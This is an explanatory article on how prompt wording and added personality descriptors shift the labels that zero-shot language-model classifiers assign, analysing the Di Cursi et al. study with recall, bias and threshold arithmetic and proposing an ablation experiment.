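# How prompt wording and added descriptors shift the labels given by zero-shot language-model classifiers

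## What does it mean for a prompt to shift a classifier's labels?

Text classification is the task of assigning texts labels from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, toxic or not toxic, or one of ten news topics. In zero-shot classification, a large language model assigns the labels by following written instructions, called the prompt, without any labelled examples. Social scientists use this method to code speeches, survey answers and party manifestos. The labels depend on the prompt as well as on the texts.

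Even small changes in wording can shift labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test of several phrasings of one prompt, all with the same intended meaning. Restructuring the clauses changed the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings, while substituting synonyms changed them by about 3, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Adding content can also shift labels. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) found that adding descriptions of personality traits to a minimal prompt made the models more likely to report that a trait was present. Such a shift may be a fault or an improvement, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

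### From instructions to a label

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, sorted prompts by the number of worked examples in them: typically 10 to 100 for few-shot, one for one-shot, and none for zero-shot. None of these settings involves retraining the model. The paper called zero-shot use "unfairly hard" in some cases because, without examples, even a person may be unsure what form the answer should take.

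A classification prompt can have up to five parts: a role for the model to adopt, the task, definitions of the labels, a rule for the form of the answer, and the text to classify. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains that, with chat models, the standing instructions can go into a system message and each text into a user message. The definitions can be elaborate. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) wrote prompts for classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Their prompt for "climate security" defines the label as framing climate change as an international security threat, then gives one rule each for Yes, No and borderline cases, such as sea-level threats "without security jurisdiction". It also includes synonyms for the label and a summary of the original study.

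A minimal prompt gives little more than the task and the allowed labels. An enriched prompt adds descriptors, which are definitions, typical statements, adjectives or other cues to what a label covers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of documents in sixteen categories, compares three zero-shot prompts with the same role, category list and answer format. The first gives only the category names, the second defines each category by what the collection contains, and the third uses generic dictionary definitions. The second prompt's definition of "budget" includes campaign contribution requests and check stubs, which few readers would guess from the word.

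A descriptor can change both what the label means and how readily the model applies it. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague set of coding rules raised agreement among human coders too. If labels change after someone adds a definition, the model may simply be following better instructions.

The last step is to read a label off the model's output. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used two methods. One searches the generated reply for an allowed label. If it finds none or more than one, it assigns no label and the reply is an invalid output. The other skips the reply and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the label words. This always produces a label, even when all the probabilities are tiny and the choice between them is close to random. The paper's "minimal" prompts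 contain no instruction at all, so they are barer than minimal prompts as defined above.

### The four possible outcomes

For a yes-or-no label, every valid answer falls into one of four cells. The positive class is the label that means the property is present, even if the property is undesirable. In toxicity detection, for example, the positive class is "toxic".

| | Model answers "present" | Model answers "absent" |
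|---|---|---|
| **Truly present** | true positive | false negative |
| **Truly absent** | false positive | true negative |

Positive recall is the share of truly positive texts that the model labels positive, and negative recall is the share of truly negative texts that it labels negative. Precision for the positive class is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all its labels that are correct.

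The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro-F1 is usually the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. Aarab (2026) chose macro-F1 as the main measure for *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 datasets for zero-shot classification, because it gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, and also reported accuracy. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that a second formula is also called "macro-F1", and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5.

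The "true" labels in such a table are reference labels, often assigned by human coders, and Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single correct label.

Two further quantities come from the same table. Prevalence is the true share of positive texts. The predicted positive rate is the share of valid answers in which the model reports the property as present. A simple identity connects them:

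**predicted positive rate = prevalence × positive recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − negative recall)**

The first term counts the positive texts that the model finds, and the second counts the negative texts that it wrongly flags. The formula holds exactly for one fixed set of validly labelled texts, but applying it to new texts requires the two recalls to stay the same. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. It shows that when a class is rare, false alarms can make up much of what the model flags. If one view in a thousand breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless views, about half of the flagged views are false alarms.

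The predicted positive rate alone does not determine the prevalence. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) makes this point about medical tests, and it also applies to text labels. A classifier can label 50% of texts positive when 20% are actually positive, if its positive recall is 90% and its negative recall is 60%, or when 80% are actually positive, if its positive recall is 60% and its negative recall is 90%.

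### Two prompts with the same accuracy

In an invented example, 50 texts have some property and 50 do not. One model labels all 100 twice, first with prompt A and then with prompt B, and every answer is valid.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 25 | 45 |
| False negatives | 25 | 5 |
| False positives | 5 | 25 |
| True negatives | 45 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
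| Precision (positive class) | 83% | 64% |
| Positive recall | 50% | 90% |
| Negative recall | 90% | 50% |
| Predicted positive rate | 30% | 70% |

The prompts look interchangeable in the accuracy and macro-F1 rows, but using them to estimate how common the property is would give 30% with one and 70% with the other.

This is because accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the predicted positive rate depends on their difference. The predicted positive rate minus the prevalence equals the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the number of texts. Both prompts make 30 errors, so with 50 positive texts, the predicted positive rate for either prompt can lie anywhere from 20% to 80%.

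A milder version of this occurs with real models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten recent models judged whether answers to 600 hard questions were correct, given the right answer for comparison. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail in the prompt did not significantly affect it. But false positives (wrong answers accepted as correct) made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and only 52.4% with the longest. Because there were so few errors, the subtraction above gives a shift of only about two percentage points in the predicted positive rate. The longer prompts also included worked examples, so the comparison is not zero-shot, and the reference labels came partly from the judges' own consensus. Still, more detail made these models less inclined to answer "yes".

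### Shift, positive bias and favourability bias

A positive-rate shift is the change in the predicted positive rate when the prompt changes and the texts stay the same. From A to B, the shift is 40 percentage points. Measuring it requires no reference labels because it only compares the predictions made under two prompts.

Positive bias is a predicted positive rate above the prevalence, so it does require the truth, or at least a good estimate of it. Prompt B has a positive bias of 20 points. Prompt A errs by the same amount in the opposite direction. (Opitz uses "bias" for something else, the number of times a classifier predicts a class, whatever the truth may be.)

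Shift and bias are different quantities, so a shift toward "present" can improve the labels. Suppose a third prompt, C, produces 37 true positives and 13 false positives. Its predicted positive rate is 50%, equal to the prevalence. Moving from A to C shifts the rate 20 points toward the positive class, removes A's bias, and raises accuracy to 74%. Moving from C to B shifts the rate another 20 points in the same direction but makes the labels worse.

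Starting points as lopsided as A are easy to find. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. With "AI" as the positive class, recall was at most 16% for every model under each of five prompt versions. In the main study's corpus, 239 of 300 messages were AI-written, a prevalence of 80%. With that mix, the predicted positive rate would have been at most 33%, even if a model had also labeled every human message "AI". Almost any prompt change that produced more "AI" labels would therefore have brought the predicted rate closer to the prevalence.

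Favourability bias is a tendency to give socially desirable labels, whichever class they belong to. For Agreeableness, it looks the same as positive bias, because "present" is also the socially desirable label. The two can be distinguished with Neuroticism, where positive bias produces too many "present" labels and favourability bias produces too many "absent" ones. Researchers conflate the two. For example, Di Cursi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, use "positivity bias" both for GPT-4's tendency to answer "high" and for GPT-3's tendency towards high Openness and low Neuroticism.

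Language-model classifiers may favor flattering labels. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites evidence that models overstate extraversion and understate neuroticism when they take personality tests about themselves. This bias may not carry over to labelling other people's text, which is a different task.

### Class balance and the label mix

"Balanced" is another word with two uses. It can refer to class balance, which is how close positive recall and negative recall are, or to the label mix of a dataset, which is how many texts truly belong to each class. Opitz complains that papers often justify their choice of metric by citing "imbalance" without explaining the term.

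The invented texts are evenly split between the two classes, but prompts A and B are both unbalanced, each with a recall of 90% on one class and 50% on the other. If those recalls stay the same but only 10 of the 100 texts are positive, accuracy becomes 86% for A and 54% for B. With 90 positive texts, the two accuracies swap. Neither prompt has become better or worse at recognising either class. Accuracy changes because, as Opitz notes, it depends on the dataset's class mix.

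The average of the two recalls avoids this problem because it doesn't change with the mix. But it is 70% for both prompts, so the shift is visible only when the two recalls are reported separately.

### Moving the line or seeing more clearly

The results for prompts A, B and C could all come from one unchanged ranking of the 100 texts (50 positive again), ordered from the strongest evidence for the property to the weakest. In such a ranking, the top 30 texts could contain 25 positive texts, the next 20 could contain 12, the next 20 could contain 8, and the last 30 could contain 5. The decision threshold is the point in the ranking at which the model switches from "present" to "absent". A threshold after the first 30 texts gives the result for prompt A, one after 50 gives the result for prompt C, and one after 70 gives the result for prompt B.

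Better discrimination means ranking the texts so that the two classes are separated more cleanly at any threshold. Suppose a prompt D led the model to rank 45 positive texts in the top 50 and label those 50 "present". Accuracy would be 90%. The predicted positive rate would be 50%, just as with C, so switching from A to either prompt would shift the rate by 20 points. The size of a shift therefore does not show whether a prompt improved discrimination or only lowered the threshold for "present".

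Laubrock's pilot shows why the difference matters. The models also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to rate AI messages higher than human ones, so a lower threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ordered the messages worse than chance, so a lower threshold would have tended to label human messages as AI before it picked up the actual AI messages. The total number of messages labeled AI would have become more accurate, but the individual labels would have stayed poor.

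Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects for a related decision, whether to refuse a request. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of explicitness. The prompts mostly shifted the threshold for refusing. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The effects on how well models told unsafe requests from safe ones were smaller and varied in direction between models. More explicit wording increased refusals without reliably improving that distinction. The result strongly suggests but does not establish that the same holds for text classification, because a refusal is an action rather than a label and the three proprietary models were tested on samples of only 28 to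 30 requests.

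## What happened when personality descriptors were added to the prompt?

Di Cursi and colleagues studied automatic personality prediction, which infers people's personalities from what they have written. They ran four small open models on the same texts twice, once with a minimal prompt and once with a prompt enriched by personality descriptors. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-4, but only with the minimal prompt. The enriched prompt nearly always raised positive recall and lowered negative recall. This sometimes corrected a lean towards the label "absent", but more often it added to a lean towards "present". With either prompt, most of the labels were little better than guesses.

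### From questionnaire scores to yes-or-no labels

The traits are the Big Five, the standard set in personality psychology. *Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition* (Celli, Pianesi and colleagues, 2013) describes each trait as a scale with two ends: Openness (insightful or unimaginative), Conscientiousness (organized or careless), Extraversion (sociable or shy), Agreeableness (friendly or uncooperative) and Neuroticism (neurotic or calm). Di Cursi and colleagues reduced each scale to a label of 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent", and had the models judge one trait at a time.

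The reference labels come from personality tests that the writers took, not from anyone reading the texts. Researchers later divided the test scores into a high group and a low group. A label of "present" for Extraversion therefore means that the writer scored fairly high on a test, whether or not the text gives any sign of it.

The first of the three datasets, Essays, holds 2,467 stream-of-consciousness pieces, each by a different student. Celli and colleagues split the personality scores at the median, so about half the essays are positive for each trait, from 50% for Neuroticism to 53% for Agreeableness.

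MyPersonality covers 250 Facebook users who wrote about 9,900 status updates and filled in a 100-item questionnaire. Di Cursi and colleagues merged each user's updates into one profile, averaging about 40 updates. Celli and colleagues report a median split here too, but the classes are uneven for some traits, with 70% of the profiles positive for Openness and only 40% for Neuroticism. The median probably came from a larger group of users, since splitting at the median of these 250 would have put about half the profiles in each class.

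The third dataset, Pandora, consists of Reddit posts. For *PANDORA Talks* (2020), Gjurković, Karan and colleagues searched for users who had posted their results from online personality tests, and found Big Five scores for 1,608 of them. The tests reported results in different formats, so the team converted them to percentiles. Di Cursi and colleagues used 14,221 texts from this source and split the percentiles into two classes, with about 45% of the texts in the positive class for Openness. That share is surprisingly low, because the average user in Gjurković and colleagues' data was at the 62nd percentile for Openness, and a cut at the 50th would probably have put most users in the positive class. Either the cut was higher, or the less open users contributed more of the texts. There are about nine texts for every labelled user, so many texts must share an author and therefore a label.

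Splitting students at the median score makes the task hard in a way that no prompt can fix. Two students with almost the same score can get opposite labels, and a language model that reads one essay at a time has no information about where the median lies.

Even systems trained on labelled examples do poorly on such data. Two of the eight teams in the 2013 workshop that Celli and colleagues organised reported results for Essays alone. Averaged over the five traits, one reached an F1 score of 0.57 and the other an accuracy of 56%, where guessing would give about 50%. Results on MyPersonality ranged from about 0.59 to 0.90, but the dataset is small and the organisers let each team choose its own test set.

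### The two prompts

In the minimal prompt for GPT-4, Di Cursi and colleagues named the trait and told the model to classify the text, using 1 for "high or moderate levels" of the trait and 0 for "low levels". They also told it to rely on semantic and contextual cues and to answer with a single character. They gave the open models stricter rules about answer format because those models were more likely to refuse or ramble. The wording refers to the text rather than the writer because many models decline anything that looks like a psychological assessment of a person.

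The enriched prompt first gives the model the role of an expert in personality prediction. The model must then estimate whether the style of the text reflects the trait, answering 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent", based on explicit and implicit cues such as tone, content, emotional framing and vocabulary. Descriptors from three sources follow.

| Descriptor | Source | Example for Openness | Label it describes |
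|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the trait | Costa and McCrae's NEO personality inventory (1992) | "imaginative and sensitive to art and beauty" | mainly "present" |
| Typical statements | International Personality Item Pool | "Have a vivid imagination" | "present" only |
| Adjectives | A 1990 paper by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg | "curious", "poetic"; "dull", "narrow" | both |

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of short self-descriptions that researchers may freely edit and recombine. Each statement counts either for or against a trait. For example, agreeing with "Am the life of the party" raises a person's Extraversion score, while agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" lowers it. Questionnaires normally alternate the two kinds, partly because people who see only one kind may start giving the same answer to everything.

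Di Cursi and colleagues compiled twenty statements for each trait but included in the prompt only those that indicate the trait is present, ranging from ten for Extraversion to fifteen for Neuroticism. They reversed the scoring for Neuroticism because the IPIP scale measures its opposite, Emotional Stability. For example, "Get stressed out easily" lowers a person's score on the original scale, so they treated it as a sign of Neuroticism.

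The adjectives cover both ends of each trait, and some of those for "present" are unflattering. The Extraversion list includes "boastful" and "reckless" as well as "merry" and "witty", and the Conscientiousness list includes "pompous" and "prudish". So even for traits that people generally like to have, a model biased only toward flattering the writer would have had grounds in the prompt for answering "absent" as well as "present".

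The descriptors are the most obvious difference between the two prompts, but the role, the question and the meaning of "1" also changed.

### A low bar that few experiments cleared

The four open models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3, which is smaller than the others. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Di Cursi and colleagues ran the models for about a month on three machines with modest graphics cards. They set the temperature to 0 so that each model would always pick its most probable next word instead of sampling among several. This removes most of the randomness from the answers, so a difference between the two prompts is unlikely to be due to sampling.

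Each experiment combines one model, one dataset, one trait and one prompt. Five models, three datasets and five traits make 75 experiments with the minimal prompt. Di Cursi and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the enriched-prompt round to save time and money, so that round adds 60 experiments, for a total of 135.

An answer counted as valid if it began with 0 or 1. The enriched prompt reduced invalid answers to nearly zero in most settings, including Phi-3 on Essays, where about four in five answers to the minimal prompt were invalid. But Llama on Pandora gave more invalid answers with the enriched prompt. The scores below exclude invalid answers.

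Di Cursi and colleagues looked for an F1 score of at least 0.5 on both classes to find experiments in which the model had learned anything from the text. This threshold is low, since tossing a coin for each text would score about 0.5 on both classes when they are equal in size, but it excludes models that give nearly everyone the same label. For Openness, answering "present" for every essay would give an F1 score of 0.68 on the positive class but zero on the negative class.

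Only 13 of the 135 experiments passed, six with the minimal prompt and seven with the enriched one. Two of the six used GPT-4, which was tested only with the minimal prompt, so a fair comparison of the prompts includes only the four open models. They passed four of 60 experiments with the minimal prompt and seven of 60 with the enriched one. Of the 13 passes, seven were for Agreeableness, three were for Openness, and none were for Extraversion. Only one was on the Pandora dataset. Even in the experiments that passed, accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 60.8%.

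### How Llama's labels changed on the Essays

The shift is easiest to see in Llama's results on Essays. The classes are nearly equal in size, and almost all of Llama's answers were valid with both prompts, so the two sets of results cover nearly the same texts. Each cell below gives the figure for the minimal prompt first, then the figure for the enriched one. The predicted positive rates follow from the recalls and the prevalence, by the identity in the previous section.

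| Trait | Negative recall | Positive recall | Accuracy | Predicted positive rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.84 → 0.98 | 57.9% → 52.0% | 77% → 98% | 52% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.46 → 0.34 | 0.62 → 0.75 | 53.8% → 55.1% | 58% → 71% | 51% |
| Extraversion | 0.38 → 0.15 | 0.64 → 0.89 | 51.2% → 53.2% | 63% → 87% | 52% |
| Agreeableness | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 52.3% → 56.0% | 51% → 69% | 53% |
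| Neuroticism | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.96 → 1.00 | 52.1% → 50.5% | 93% → 99% | 50% |

Adding the descriptors raised positive recall and lowered negative recall for all five traits. For Openness, Llama already labeled far too many students open with the minimal prompt, about 77% (0.516 × 0.84 + 0.484 × 0.70) when the true share was 51.6%. The descriptors raised this to about 97.5% (0.516 × 0.98 + 0.484 × 0.97).

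Accuracy is a confusing measure of this shift because it rose for Conscientiousness, Extraversion and Agreeableness and fell for Openness and Neuroticism, even though the labels shifted in the same direction every time. The changes in accuracy were also small. With about 2,460 essays, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point. The 1.3-point gain for Conscientiousness could therefore well be noise, though the 3.7-point gain for Agreeableness probably isn't.

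With the minimal prompt, Llama labeled 51% of the students agreeable, very close to the true 53%. But it was wrong about individual students nearly as often as it was right, and answering "present" for every student would have been slightly more accurate. The enriched prompt slightly improved the individual labels but raised the estimated share of agreeable students to 16 percentage points above the true figure.

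The enriched prompt separated the classes only slightly better. The average of the recalls for the two classes rose from 0.525 to 0.545 for Agreeableness, from 0.51 to 0.52 for Extraversion, and from 0.54 to 0.545 for Conscientiousness. A value of 0.5 means that the model labels truly positive and truly negative texts "present" at the same rate. The predicted positive rate changed far more, by 12 to 24 points, which suggests that the enriched prompt mostly lowered Llama's threshold for "present".

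For Openness and Neuroticism, average recall fell to about 0.505. A model that gives almost every text the same label will have an average recall near 0.5 even if it could rank the texts well, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Llama became worse at telling the classes apart.

The Neuroticism row points to a positive bias, towards answering "present", rather than a favourability bias, because the label is unflattering and Llama gave it to nearly everyone. Llama labelled 93% of the students neurotic with the minimal prompt, and with the enriched prompt it answered "absent" for only about 15 of the 2,466 essays. Some of the excess may come from the genre, since students who write down whatever is on their minds may well write about their worries. But the genre cannot explain the change between prompts, because the essays were the same.

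Several common measures would not have revealed these changes. The precision of Llama's "present" labels for Extraversion was 0.52 with the minimal prompt and 0.53 with the enriched one, while the predicted positive rate rose from 63% to 87%. When a model can hardly tell the classes apart, about half of its "present" labels will be right on an evenly split dataset, however many it assigns. For Openness, the F1 score of the positive class even rose from 0.67 to 0.68, which is the score for always answering "present". Di Cursi and colleagues concluded from patterns like these that recall for each class is the most informative measure to report. They found that gaps in precision between the classes mostly reflected the label mix, while gaps in recall varied widely between models.

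### The same shift in other models, and two exceptions

With the enriched prompt, Mistral labeled nearly every text in Essays as positive for Neuroticism. With the minimal prompt, its predicted positive rate was about 70%, its negative recall was 0.38, and its positive recall was 0.77. Its accuracy of 57.3% was one of the better results on this dataset, about level with the trained systems of 2013. The enriched prompt raised the predicted positive rate to 99% and positive recall to 1.00, but negative recall fell to 0.01 and accuracy to 50.5%, leaving the labels nearly useless. The change was milder for Openness, where negative recall fell from 0.47 to 0.29, positive recall rose from 0.69 to 0.79, and accuracy dropped from 58.4% to 54.8%.

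When the labels are unevenly distributed, the same kind of change can look like an improvement. On MyPersonality, where 70% of the profiles are positive for Openness, the enriched prompt raised Llama's accuracy on that trait from 58.7% to 63.2%, still below the 70% it would have scored by always answering "present". Its positive recall rose from 0.61 to 0.82, but its negative recall fell from 0.53 to 0.18. With the enriched prompt, Llama therefore labelled 82% of the open users "present" and also 82% of the users who were not open. Its answers no longer carried any information about who was open, and its accuracy rose only because most users were.

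Di Cursi and colleagues describe the effect as systematic, but say only that enriched prompts "almost always" improve the positive class at the expense of the negative one. Phi-3 moved the other way on two traits in Essays. For Conscientiousness, its negative recall rose from 0.19 to 0.64 and its positive recall fell from 0.80 to 0.49, so its predicted positive rate fell from about 80% to 43%. For Agreeableness, the rate fell from about 82% to 54%. These changes are among the largest in the study, and both enriched-prompt results were among the 13 experiments that passed the bar. The changes are hard to interpret, though, because so many of Phi-3's answers to the minimal prompt were invalid that the "before" figures cover only about 400 essays. On Openness, Extraversion and Neuroticism, where many answers were also invalid, Phi-3 moved towards "present" like the other models.

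GPT-4 never received the descriptors, so its results don't measure their effect. They do show that a model can over-report traits without descriptors. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4's negative recall for Openness on Essays was 0.26 and its positive recall was 0.79, so it called about 77% of the students open, the same share as Llama. The wording "high or moderate" may have contributed, because a student with middling Openness would count as a 1 under that instruction but has about an even chance of being a 0 in the reference labels.

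### The case in which the shift helped

The study's best combination of accuracy and class balance came from an enriched prompt. Mistral, labelling Agreeableness on MyPersonality, reached 60.8% accuracy, with recall of 0.62 for the negative class and 0.60 for the positive class. With the minimal prompt, Mistral had heavily favoured "absent" on this task, with a low F1 score for the positive class and a high one for the negative class. The descriptors shifted its labels towards "present", as they usually did, which brought the two classes close to balance.

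Of the 250 users, 134 were agreeable by self-report and 116 were not. With the enriched prompt, Mistral correctly labelled 80 of the 134 "present" but also gave that label to 44 of the 116. In total it labelled 124 users "present", or 49.6%, compared with 53.6% by self-report, so it still had a small negative bias.

Di Cursi and colleagues identify this as the only case that is reliable on every measure, and they interpret it as showing the "corrective effect of enriched linguistic cues". A single result is limited support for that claim.

 

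Mistral was right about 152 of the 250 users, compared with 134 for always answering "present". With a sample this small, the sampling error on the accuracy is about three percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 67%. The result is also the best of 135 experiments, so it probably owes something to luck. A second dataset, Essays, partly supports it. The enriched prompt also moved Mistral from a lean towards "absent" to a fairly even result on Agreeableness there, with a negative recall of 0.62 and a positive recall of 0.50, but accuracy was only 55.6%, against 53.1% for always answering "present".

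A lower threshold alone could have produced the better balance, so the improvement doesn't show that the descriptors helped Mistral recognise agreeable users. With only a single 0 or 1 per user, we can't tell whether the ranking improved.

### Conclusions and limits

Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that current models, used without further training, are not yet suitable for predicting personality from text. They call prompt design pivotal to getting usable answers and to the balance between "present" and "absent" labels, and they treat the positive bias as a side effect that researchers need to measure and correct. They recommend reporting the proportion of each label alongside the results for each class, and evaluating separately whether the answers are valid, whether they are biased, and how well the model classifies. As remedies, they suggest calibrated decision rules, a few labelled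 examples in the prompt, or light retraining.

They also argue that enriched prompts let small open models match GPT-4 on the traits where GPT-4 does best. The figures support this in a few cases, but the comparison is uneven. They tested the small models with both prompts but GPT-4 only with the plain one, so we don't know how GPT-4 would have done with descriptors.

One limit the researchers acknowledge is the yes-or-no format, which reduces a graded trait to two categories and interacts with uneven label proportions. They defend it as the usual format in the field, which allows comparison with older systems. They tested only zero-shot prompts, and they concede that GPT-4's instructions differed slightly from those for the other models.

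The choice of models limits the findings most. Di Cursi and colleagues left out very large open models because they lacked the computing power, and they defend the small ones as a practical choice for researchers with few resources. The four models that received both prompts have eight billion parameters or fewer and date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4, the only large model in the study, came out in 2023. The results therefore show a shift in small models that were already dated when the study appeared in November 2025, but the study did not measure how descriptors affect any large model.

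## Did the descriptors cause the shift, or the way the prompt presented them?

The enriched prompt that Di Cursi and colleagues wrote added descriptors to the minimal one, but it also changed the role and the question, and most of its descriptors were cues for "present". The study therefore shows that one whole prompt produced more "present" labels than another, but it can't show which part of the prompt caused the difference.

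### Most of the cues pointed to "present"

Di Cursi and colleagues published their templates and word lists. Of the 100 typical statements in the appendix, the enriched prompts include only the 63 that indicate a trait is present, with the rule that a text reflecting them should get a "1". The prompts omit the other 37 and have no matching rule for "0".

The adjectives cover both labels, but unevenly. The table shows the share of cues in the prompt, counting both statements and adjectives, that are for "1". The last column gives the change in Llama's predicted positive rate on Essays, in percentage points.

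| Trait | Statements for "1" (used) | Statements for "0" (left out) | Adjectives for "1" | Adjectives for "0" | Share of cues for "1" | Llama's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 13 | 7 | 23 | 5 | 88% | +20 |
| Conscientiousness | 11 | 9 | 52 | 22 | 74% | +12 |
| Extraversion | 10 | 10 | 44 | 26 | 68% | +24 |
| Neuroticism | 15 | 5 | 23 | 20 | 66% | +6 |
| Agreeableness | 14 | 6 | 36 | 45 | 53% | +18 |

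Agreeableness is the only trait with more adjectives for "0" than for "1", and the one-sided statements tip even that list slightly towards "present".

These proportions don't seem to have driven the shift, because the traits with the most lopsided cues did not clearly shift the most. Openness has the most lopsided cues and a large shift, but Agreeableness has nearly balanced cues and a shift almost as large. Across the five traits, the correlation between the share of cues for "1" and the size of Llama's shift is only 0.14.

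That figure is partly misleading because Llama already labelled 93% of the essays neurotic with the minimal prompt, which left little room for a rise. We can allow for this by measuring the fraction of "absent" labels that disappeared, which is about 90% for both Openness and Neuroticism, 65% for Extraversion, 37% for Agreeableness and 30% for Conscientiousness. The correlation then rises to 0.44. But with only five traits, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the data can suggest a pattern but can't establish one or rule one out.

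Mistral's results on Essays do not fit this pattern. Its predicted positive rate rose by 14 points for Openness, where adjectives for "1" outnumber those for "0" by almost five to one, and by about 30 points for Neuroticism, where the two lists are nearly equal in length.

The number of statements on a list may be the wrong measure, though, because the rule doesn't specify how many of them a text must reflect. If one or two are enough, a short list of common experiences could produce more "present" labels than a long list of rare ones. The Neuroticism list, for example, includes "Worry about things" and "Get caught up in my problems," which would fit a great many of the essays.

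### What else differed between the prompts

The descriptors came with several other changes. The table also includes the prompt for GPT-4.

| | Minimal prompt, open models | Enriched prompt, open models | GPT-4's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Psychological text classifier | Expert in personality prediction | None |
| Question | Whether the trait "is expressed", judging the content | Whether the trait is "reflected in the style" | Classify the text by the trait |
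| Evidence to use | Content of the text, not the person | Explicit and implicit cues, such as tone and vocabulary | Semantic and contextual cues |
| Meaning of "1" | Present in the text | Present | High or moderate levels |
| Output rule | One digit, no explanation | No separate rule | One character, 0 or 1 |
| Length | About 70 words | Over 200 words for Agreeableness | About 45 words |

Some of these changes could plausibly raise the predicted positive rate by themselves. A student may write in a way that seems curious without ever expressing curiosity in the essay's content. A prompt that allows the model to use implicit cues therefore gives it more grounds for answering "present", even if the prompt adds no adjectives.

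Rewording a question can change how often a model gives each answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several phrasings of the same classification questions. When the question took a yes-or-no form instead of a neutral one, Llama 3.1 8B gave 92% more correct negative answers and 12% more incorrect ones. This shift towards "no" is the opposite of the shift in the personality study, so it doesn't explain that study's result, but the new question may still have affected the labels.

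GPT-4's results can't separate these causes because it received only one prompt. Comparing them with the open models' results under the minimal prompt doesn't work either, because both the model and the wording differ. The only difference in wording that Di Cursi and colleagues mention is the stricter output rules for the open models, but their templates also define "1" differently. GPT-4 was explicitly instructed to count moderate levels of a trait as positive, while the open models were not told how much of a trait was enough.

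### An experiment that would separate the causes

The usual way to find out which part of a prompt matters is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part at a time. Here, every condition would use the same texts, and all the new prompts would share the enriched prompt's role, question and output rule. They would differ only in what fills the space for descriptors:

- nothing
- descriptors for "1" only
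- descriptors for "0" only
- equal numbers of both, with those for "1" first
- the same balanced lists in reverse order, with those for "0" first
- irrelevant text of the same length as the descriptors

At least five explanations are worth testing. The prompt may contain more cues for one label, leading the model to favour it. Describing a trait in detail, even describing its absence, may make the model more inclined to find it. A longer prompt may raise the predicted positive rate whatever it contains. The new role and question may cause the entire shift. Or the model may favour whichever label's descriptors come first. The table shows how each of these effects alone would change the predicted positive rate relative to the minimal prompt.

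| Filling | Uneven cues | Any description of the trait | Longer prompt | New role and question | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change | No change | Rise | No change |
| "1" only | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| "0" only | Fall | Rise | Rise | Rise | Fall |
| Balanced, "1" first | No change | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Balanced, "0" first | No change | Rise | Rise | Rise | Fall |
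| Irrelevant text | No change | No change | Rise | Rise | No change |

The row for "1" only is closest to what Di Cursi and colleagues ran, but it is the least informative because all five explanations predict a rise. The row for "0" only is much more useful because a fall there would count against three of the five.

More than one explanation may be true, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction. If the empty template raised the rate by 5 points and the descriptors for "1" raised it by another 15, the new role and question would account for about a quarter of the total increase.

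The position of the irrelevant text could affect the result, since models in multiple-choice tests can favour an option simply because it is longer. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports this across several datasets and several models that answer questions about images. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) describes a way to test for it in text by lengthening one option with true but useless detail, so that "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The personality experiment should therefore have two versions of the filler, one in a neutral position and one attached to the label "1". If the model assigns "1" more often only with the second version, that would mean it favours the label with more text beside it, whatever the text is about.

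Essays would be the best dataset for this. If a fifth of the labels changed between two conditions, the sampling error of the shift would be about one percentage point with its 2,467 texts and nearly three with the 250 profiles in MyPersonality. Running the six conditions on Essays with all five traits and the four open models would take about 300,000 answers. The original study collected more than twice as many from those models, though mostly for much shorter texts. Llama's Neuroticism labels would be a poor test of any rise, since they start so close to 100%.

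### Studies that ran parts of it

None of the studies below ran this whole set of conditions on personality descriptors, but several ran something close to one of them.

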